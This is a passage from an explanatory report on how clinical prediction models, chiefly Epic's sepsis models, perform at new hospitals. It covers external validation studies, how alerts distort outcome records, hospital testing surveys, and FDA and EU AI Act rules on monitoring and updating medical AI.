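The paper distinguishes three situations by how much local data a hospital has. With very few patients, the hospital should use the outside model as it is; with more, it should refit that model to its own patients; and with a large number, it should ignore the outside data and train from scratch. For boosted trees, refitting keeps the rules that split patients at each branch and changes only the values at the ends of the branches. Each new value is a weighted average of the old one and the one that best fits the local data. This requires less data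 than learning new trees.

*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* uses data from a European university hospital and MIMIC-IV, and similarly concludes that outside models and data are useful only when local data are scarce or unavailable. Logistic regression and other simple models transferred between the two hospitals more reliably than boosted trees and neural networks, which often overfitted to local patterns.

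How much data separates these situations depends on the outcome and on how unusual the hospital is. A hospital can determine which situation it is in by setting aside some of its own patients with known outcomes and comparing the outside model, a refitted version and a purely local model on them.

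## Sepsis models observed in hospital use

American hospitals often adopt an outside model without first checking its predictions against their own patients' outcomes. The best-studied example predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, whose software stores the records of more than 325 million patients, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It is a logistic regression that scores each patient from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

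### The first Epic model

Epic built its sepsis prediction model on 405,000 patient encounters from three healthcare organisations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, which was not one of the three, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

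Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The model found 33% of the cases, which is slightly better than the 18% that the same number of random alerts would have found. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

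Epic disputed the findings. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false positives. A higher threshold would do that, but it would also make the model miss even more cases. The AUROC would stay at 0.63 because it is calculated across all thresholds.

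Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the model and got an AUROC of 0.65. The 11 estimates ran from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the bottom of Epic's range. Patel and colleagues attribute 99.7% of the variation between estimates to real differences rather than chance. That percentage is high partly because the samples were so large that even small differences would stand out. The range is more useful to a hospital because it includes one site where the model was barely better than random ranking. The estimates are also not fully independent, because two of the three studies used Michigan patients from overlapping dates and the third supplied the other nine estimates from a single hospital network.

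### Patients, definitions and timing

Domain shift is an obvious explanation for the gap between Epic's figures and everyone else's. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in the nine-hospital study, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients. Such a change in case mix can lower the AUROC even if every probability is correct, as it did for the chest-pain model when older patients arrived. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, compared with 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. But among the other five hospitals, the AUROC tended to rise with the sepsis rate, so the pattern depends heavily on a few sites.

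A second explanation is that Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of those researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's. Singh thinks Epic's definition is imprecise and of little clinical use, though he doesn't consider its analysis wrong.

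Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a copy of Epic's second model on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts health system and compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition for hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one most common in clinical research, and 0.85 under the one for public-health surveillance. Changing only the definition therefore changed the AUROC by as much as 0.09. The effect may differ in size for the first model, but Dutta and colleagues cite a study that tested that model against diagnosis codes and got 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

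The third explanation is that the first model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model can score well by repeating the doctor's judgement. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) by changing which scores they counted in data from 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. They also built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders.

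| Scores counted | Epic's first model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | not reported |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Until the first order suggesting suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The orders in the last row are for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the criteria. Epic told TechTarget that the model's purpose was to identify patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss, but before the first order it ranked patients no better than chance. The comparison model's AUROC also fell, by 0.09, presumably because less information is available early in a stay. Reliance on orders such as those for antibiotics may therefore explain only the further 0.06 that Epic's model lost.

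Using antibiotics as an input is a design fault rather than a domain shift, and it could have inflated the results at Epic's own sites too. It could still contribute to a shift if doctors at some hospitals order antibiotics earlier than doctors at others, which would make antibiotics a spurious feature. None of these studies measured that effect.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's 0.76–0.83 is not a reliable measure of the domain shift, because at Michigan alone the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.87 depending on which scores were counted. To isolate the shift, researchers would have to test the model at Epic's original sites and at Michigan using the same definition of sepsis and the same cut-off time.

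### A second version, tuned to each hospital

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees instead of a regression, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned the model before they switched it on. Version 1 kept running in the background on the same patients. For each health system, the researchers found the score at which version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases.

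| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that were true cases | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median stay, in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 on these patients, and version 2 beat it at every site.

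The row of thresholds is a good argument for local validation. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and if Emory had used Michigan's 14, its staff would have received many more alerts. Even after tuning, the same score meant different things at different hospitals, so each hospital still has to choose a threshold using its own outcomes.

Version 2 gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers calculated the 60% without patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the rest catches only about 42% of all cases.

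The study can't show how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because Epic also changed the type of model and the outcome it was trained to predict, and no hospital ran version 2 without tuning it. The comparison used the research definition of sepsis, which version 2 was trained to predict, whereas version 1 was trained on billing codes. A hospital could isolate the effect of tuning by running tuned and untuned copies of version 2 on the same patients.

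Comparisons with older studies are even less reliable, because the AUROC depends on which patients researchers include. In the Massachusetts study, 68% of encounters were emergency-department visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis under the research definition. These patients are easy to rank below the sick ones. The AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. Emory and MetroHealth, where the median stay was about five hours, probably also had many easy cases, which may partly explain why their AUROCs were the highest. Michigan's 0.63 in the 2021 study came from hospitalised patients, so it can't be compared directly with the hospital's 0.82 for version 2.

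Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. In the Massachusetts study, removing scores that followed an order for antibiotics or blood cultures made little difference, although counting only scores from before the first lactate test lowered the AUROC under the research definition to 0.75.

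### Sepsis Watch at four other emergency departments

Duke University Hospital developed a deep-learning model, Sepsis Watch, which updates each patient's risk every hour. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments run by another organisation, Summa Health. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960. A sepsis model can evidently perform well outside the hospital that developed it, even with data from 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic was changing who came to hospital.

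These results don't show that Duke's Sepsis Watch transfers better than Epic's model, because Sepsis Watch was tested on emergency patients, while the low figures for Epic's first model came from hospital inpatients. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* pools 98 models and reports an average AUROC of 0.87, so high figures are normal in this setting. In the Massachusetts study, version 2's AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Sepsis Watch's results are still above average for emergency departments, but the four departments belong to one health system. A high AUROC also doesn't show that Duke's alert threshold would suit them.

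### When COVID-19 arrived

A model that a hospital has validated can still have problems when the hospital's patients change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* counts alerts from Epic's first model at the start of the pandemic, using the same threshold of 6 that Michigan used.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
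| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 would be 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from changes in the patients' condition.

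Those alerts could have been right, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. If the model estimated their risk of sepsis correctly, the change was a covariate shift. If COVID-19 instead produced the same vital signs and test results as bacterial sepsis without the same risk of sepsis, it was a concept shift. The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so the alert counts are compatible with either kind. A 2021 article by Finlayson and colleagues treats the episode as an example of dataset shift.

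Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts less than a month after its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses complained about the workload. Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the number of alerts felt untenable. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial infections. A daily count of alerts would have revealed the problem within weeks without outcome data, but the hospital could not have used the count to decide whether to recalibrate the model, raise the threshold or assign more staff.

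### How a useful alert distorts its own record

A hospital that does collect outcomes has to account for treatment, which can make correct predictions look too high and make recalibration harmful, even to patients who never set off an alert. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a 30% risk of developing sepsis and the other 800 have a 2% risk. The model predicts each patient's risk correctly and raises an alert above 20%. Doctors treat the flagged patients early, which prevents half of their cases.

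| | Nobody sees the alerts | Doctors act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model predicts | 76 | 76 |
| Cases among the 200 flagged patients | 60 | 30 |
| Cases among the other 800 | 16 | 16 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 30% | 15% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The model is as good as before, but it looks worse on every measure in the table and now appears to predict 65% too many cases. A sequential test would not prevent this misreading, because the drop in cases is real and the test would correctly detect it.

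If an updating rule then fitted a new intercept to these outcomes, it would multiply everyone's odds by about 0.54. The predicted risk for the 200 high-risk patients would drop to 19%, just below the threshold, and they would lose alerts that were right. The predicted risk for the other 800, whom the alerts had never affected, would fall from a correct 2% to 1.1%. Fitting a slope as well would restore the 2% but lower the high-risk patients' predicted risk to 15%, so their alerts would still stop.

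Real alerts probably have a smaller effect. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies and reports a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used an alert system. If the alerts caused all of that reduction, a model that correctly predicted deaths without alerts would appear to predict 23% too many once alerts were in use. It is hard to establish whether they did. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study of Epic's first model in which the odds of death fell by 44%, but they warn that staff may have started to recognise milder cases.

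Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Under the research definition, a patient has a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt the doctor to order both. In the example, suppose treatment prevents no cases, but the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 20 more flagged patients whose organs are failing for some other reason. The records would then show 80 cases among the flagged patients instead of 60, and 40% of the alerts would seem correct instead of 30%. Patients with sepsis whom nobody treats are also never recorded as missed cases.

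This could have inflated version 2's results in the four health systems, where doctors saw its alerts but not those of version 1. The researchers acknowledge this and give two reasons to think the effect was small. Sepsis rates did not change when version 2 arrived, and all four systems had previously used version 1's alerts, so the work routine was the same. The first reason is only partly reassuring, because the overall rate could stay constant even if more of the recorded cases were now among patients whom version 2 flagged. Better evidence comes from Massachusetts, where version 2 reached an AUROC of 0.89 even though no clinician saw its scores.

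### Keeping some outcomes unaffected

The Massachusetts researchers avoided feedback by running the model silently for more than five months before deciding whether to use it. Silent running gives clean data on the model's accuracy, but no patient benefits from the alerts during that time, and the data gradually go out of date after launch. Returning to silent running is also difficult once the alerts are in use. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both Epic models silently, but the four systems already depended on the alerts for patient care.

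After launch, a hospital could withhold a random share of alerts to keep collecting data that the alerts haven't affected. Comparing the outcomes of patients with and without alerts would also show whether the alerts help. In the example above, estimating the 30% risk to within five percentage points would take about 320 flagged patients without alerts. About 97 of them would develop sepsis, including 48 whom an alert would have protected. Estimating it to within ten points would take about 80 patients, with 12 preventable cases. Such a trial would be much harder to justify once the alerts had been shown to help.

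A hospital can adjust the outcomes for treatment without causing any deaths. If an earlier trial showed that alerts prevent half the cases, the hospital could double the 30 cases among flagged patients to get the correct total of 60. But the effect may change. If staff began to ignore some alerts, so that only 30% of cases were prevented, the hospital would record 42 cases. Doubling them would give 84, and the model would appear to underestimate the risk. The hospital could estimate the effect again from records of how doctors responded to each alert, but this would take more work and could still mislead, because doctors also act on signs of illness that are never recorded.

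The easiest check is to examine patients below the alert threshold separately. In the example, the model predicts 16 cases among them and 16 occur, which suggests that treatment rather than drift explains the shortfall among flagged patients. If sepsis had become half as common, only about eight cases would have occurred in this low-risk group. With numbers this small, the hospital would need several thousand patients to be confident of the difference. It could then fit a new intercept to the low-risk patients alone and apply it to everyone, provided that the risk had changed by the same factor in both groups. The hospital can't confirm that from outcomes below the threshold, so it would still need some flagged patients whose treatment did not depend on the alert.

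## What operators do and what the law asks of them

A few hospital systems revealed the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model by testing it on their own patients. Surveys have measured how many American hospitals report doing such tests. Regulators have begun to specify what manufacturers must check after release and what they may change.

### What hospitals report

In a national study published in *Health Affairs* in 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% tested the models for accuracy and 44% for bias, as Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025) reports. Hospitals were more likely to test locally if they built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged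 to a health system. Nong and colleagues suggest that other hospitals may lack money, technical staff or financial incentives, may underestimate the harm, or may think testing isn't required, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

The 61% probably includes only hospitals that had tested most of their models. If so, many of the remaining 39% would have tested some. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), gives more detail from the same survey. In 2023, 63% of hospitals with predictive models reported that "all" or "most" of them had been evaluated for accuracy using data from the hospital or its health system, and another 17% reported "some" or "few". For bias, 44% reported "all" or "most". Nong's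 figures are very close to these "all" or "most" figures.

The table shows the share of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models in 2024.

| Hospitals using predictive models | For accuracy | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 58% |
| In a health system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 38% |
| Using the leading records vendor | 80% | 63% |
| Using another vendor | 52% | 49% |

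The gap in accuracy testing between hospitals in health systems and independent hospitals widened from 2023 to 2024. The share that had tested all or most of their models rose from 66% to 76% in health systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

In 2024, 82% of hospitals had tested at least some models for accuracy and 15% didn't know whether they had, which leaves about 3% that reported testing none. The "don't know" group may be large because of who answered the survey. It went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer, but only 55% of hospitals listed a senior executive of that kind among those accountable for evaluating models.

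Self-reports like these can show which hospitals claim to test and whether the claim is becoming more common, but not whether the tests would catch a fault. A hospital that calculated an AUROC once, shortly after launch, could give the same answer as one that checks calibration every month. A hospital could also answer "all" because its health system had tested the models at another site, even though the AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model varied widely within one hospital network. About half the hospitals did not respond in 2024, and those that test may have been more willing to respond. The survey also covers uses as different as sepsis alerts and billing, and it excludes banks, retailers and other companies that use predictive models.

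Regulators can't fill this gap from adverse event reports. A review of the US Food and Drug Administration's database found 943 adverse events for 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). Drift itself does not count as an adverse event, so a model could become less accurate without anyone having to report it.

### Changes agreed in advance

Farhad Abtahi, one of the researchers behind AEGIS, told the Greek news site Newsbeast that most AI-based medical devices are "locked" after approval, meaning they don't learn from new data. The manufacturer must validate any change. If each recalibration also required a new application to the regulator, a manufacturer might leave a drifting model uncorrected.

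The FDA allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes within its limits need no further submission. According to a preprint by Afdideh and colleagues, the plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes, the modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and the impact assessment weighs their benefits and risks.

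Suppose a company sells the chest-pain model as an authorised device. Its plan could allow it to refit the intercept and slope to a hospital's latest 2,000 patients with known outcomes, without changing the inputs or the intended use. When the laboratory changes its troponin test and the model starts to predict too many heart attacks, the company fits the correction, tests it on patients left out of the fitting, records the test and releases the new version. Adding the type of troponin test as an input would require a new submission, unless the plan already covered it.

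Writing the test is the difficult part. An AUROC requirement would be pointless, because logistic recalibration can't change the AUROC. A minimum sensitivity could block a good correction. If doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 40%, the uncorrected model flags every patient with a positive test and catches 95% of heart attacks. The recalibrated model no longer flags the younger patients, whose true risk is 26%, and catches 71%. A rule requiring 80% sensitivity would reject the recalibrated model, even though its probabilities are nearly right and its net benefit at the 40% threshold is higher (73 per 1,000 patients, compared with 30).

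The choice of test patients matters as much, because their data must be recent as well as separate from the training data. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes the FDA's guidance as calling for sequestered test data, which developers keep apart from training. If the company had set the test patients aside before the laboratory changed its test, the recalibrated model would predict only 126 heart attacks per 1,000 of them instead of the actual 200, and would fail.

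The guidance leaves such choices largely to the manufacturer. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticizes it for not specifying how to quantify safety and effectiveness over time, and proposes measures such as the stability of calibration. FDA officials had already argued in a 2024 article that AI should be monitored where it is used, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Calls for Monitoring of AI as Tech Uses Widen in Healthcare*. *ClinGuard* (2026) cites separate guidance from 2025 in which the FDA expects ongoing performance monitoring and checks for bias across patient groups.

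The FDA also asked for public comment in 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. There is no settled standard yet. In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the agency suggests that manufacturers could benchmark a device again after modifying it, and asks how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another one.

### Monitoring duties in Europe

The FDA's guidance is not binding, but the two main European instruments are law. The Medical Devices Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI in general, and *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (2026) notes that this category includes many clinical systems.

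Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to write a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. The article does not prescribe a statistical test, an acceptable false-alarm rate or a minimum number of labelled cases.

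These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already fall under European safety law, such as medical devices.

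Article 43(4) of the Act resembles the American plan. If a provider describes a change in its technical documentation at the first assessment, it can make that change later without a new assessment. But Afdideh and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a "substantial modification", and that no European instrument yet creates an equivalent of the FDA's plan. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the AI Act by describing a recalibration in advance and still have to settle the recalibration's status under the Medical Devices Regulation.

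### AEGIS as a worked procedure

AEGIS, from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, turns these general duties into a sequence of checks. In each round, the manufacturer adds the latest batch of patients to the training data and retrains the model. It tests the new model on a fixed set of patients that it never uses for training. The preprint gives the rules for a sepsis model, in order of priority:

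1. **Reject** the new model if its sensitivity is below 65%.
2. Send it for **clinical review** if its sensitivity is below 66%, its specificity is below 60%, or its sensitivity is more than 1.5 points lower than that of the first approved model.
3. Give **conditional approval**, with extra monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or if there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
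4. **Approve** it otherwise.

A separate alarm monitors the model already in use. It goes off if that model does badly on the newest batch, either in absolute terms or compared with its result on the fixed set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. An input counts as shifted if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Keeping this alarm separate makes sense because a manufacturer may have a bad model in use and no acceptable replacement.

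Afdideh and colleagues tried the procedure on intensive-care records of 20,336 patients from one hospital, with 4,067 of them in the fixed test set.

| Round | Newest data | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 72–75% | 93% | 0.92 | Approve | no |
| 6 | Half from another hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | 0.922 | Conditional approval | no |
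| 7 | Same hospital | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0.922 | Clinical review | no |
| 8 | 100 distorted records | 69.7% | 95.6% | 0.920 | Approve | yes |
| 9 | Same hospital | 82.4% | 85.6% | 0.919 | Approve | no |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 99.9% | 0.912 | Reject | yes |

The researchers designed rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so the results show that the software follows its rules but not that the rules are good. Some of the decisions are odd. The round 8 model was less sensitive than the round 7 model, yet it got full approval while the earlier one went to review. The paper attributes this to a "gold-standard deferral" in the alarm channel, without which the round 8 model would also have gone to review.

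The AUROC column suggests that the ranking of patients hardly changed in any round, even the one with corrupted records, but the balance between missed cases and false alarms did change. A lower alert threshold would probably have restored much of the rejected model's sensitivity. In round 9, the false-alarm rate among patients without sepsis was 14%, about twice that of the first model. The round 9 model was still approved under the rules, because sensitivity is the only measure they compare with the first model's. A hospital whose nurses were already complaining about alerts might have preferred the model from round 7.

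The fall in sensitivity that triggered that model's review was also small. If sepsis is as common in the fixed set of 4,067 patients as in the first training data, the set contains about 360 cases, and a drop of 2.1 points means seven or eight more missed cases. The researchers consider the set large enough to compare sensitivities without confidence intervals, but the precision of those sensitivities depends more on the number of cases than on the total number of patients.

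The published version adds a more informative experiment that uses no engineered shift. The researchers drew batches of patients from the original hospital and from a second one, and checked whether the share of shifted inputs passed 30%. For the second hospital, the share never passed 30% in batches of up to 100 patients, but it did in 11% of batches of 200 and in every batch of 500 or 1,000. The original hospital's data produced no false alarms in 100 batches of each size.

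That is a good result for detecting a difference between hospitals, but the researchers did not test whether the difference harmed predictions. As with other tests of this kind, the score depends on the amount of data. For the same pair of hospitals, the average share of shifted inputs was 15% with 100 patients, 40% with 500 and 54% with 1,000. The score covers only the inputs, and the researchers leave concept shift for future work.

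In a second test, AEGIS governed a network that outlines brain tumours on scans. The researchers first trained the network on patients similar to the 200 in the fixed test set, who were scanned after treatment, and then gradually added scans from before surgery. The score measures how well the network's outlines overlap with those of experts, with 1 being perfect. On the fixed set, it rose to 0.742 and then fell to 0.698, so AEGIS rejected the last five models for doing worse than the one already released. But on the incoming batches of pre-surgery scans, the score rose from 0.836 to as high as 0.931.

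Whether those rejections were right depends on which patients the network will serve. If it must still handle scans taken after treatment, testing on the fixed set revealed a real loss in performance. If most future scans come from before surgery, the procedure would keep an older model in use because it does better on patients the hospital seldom sees. A fixed reference protects against gradual decline, but somebody has to decide when it no longer represents current patients. Rotalinti and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that the assumptions behind an authorisation may fail when new technology improves measurements or the population changes.

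### Whether the rules favour updating

Neither the American nor the European rules prescribe a training method. A developer may use ordinary training, IRM or GroupDRO, and a change control plan could list retraining with any of them. The duty to monitor applies whatever the method, so a developer who believes a model relies only on invariant features still has to collect evidence that it works.

The rules affect how much regulatory work each approach requires. A change control plan reduces the work of updating a model, so it helps only manufacturers that expect to make updates. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* considers the American approach particularly suited to rapid recalibration, and the European one stronger on documentation and accountability. Where the regulatory status of an update is uncertain, a model that needs fewer updates saves more paperwork. European law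 may therefore give developers a slightly stronger reason to try invariant-feature methods, provided that those methods do reduce the number of updates.

The rules probably have a larger effect on the choice between kinds of update. A manufacturer can fully describe a new intercept and slope in advance, because only two numbers will change. The effects of a full refit on each group of patients are harder to foresee, which makes it harder to write a convincing protocol for one. A company might therefore recalibrate a model that needs refitting because its plan covers recalibration.

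Both approaches still depend on data that the manufacturer may not have. The legal duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, but the hospitals have the data on outcomes. Only 38% of independent American hospitals that use predictive models say they evaluate all or most of them after launch, so a manufacturer with many such customers would have to arrange much of the data collection itself.
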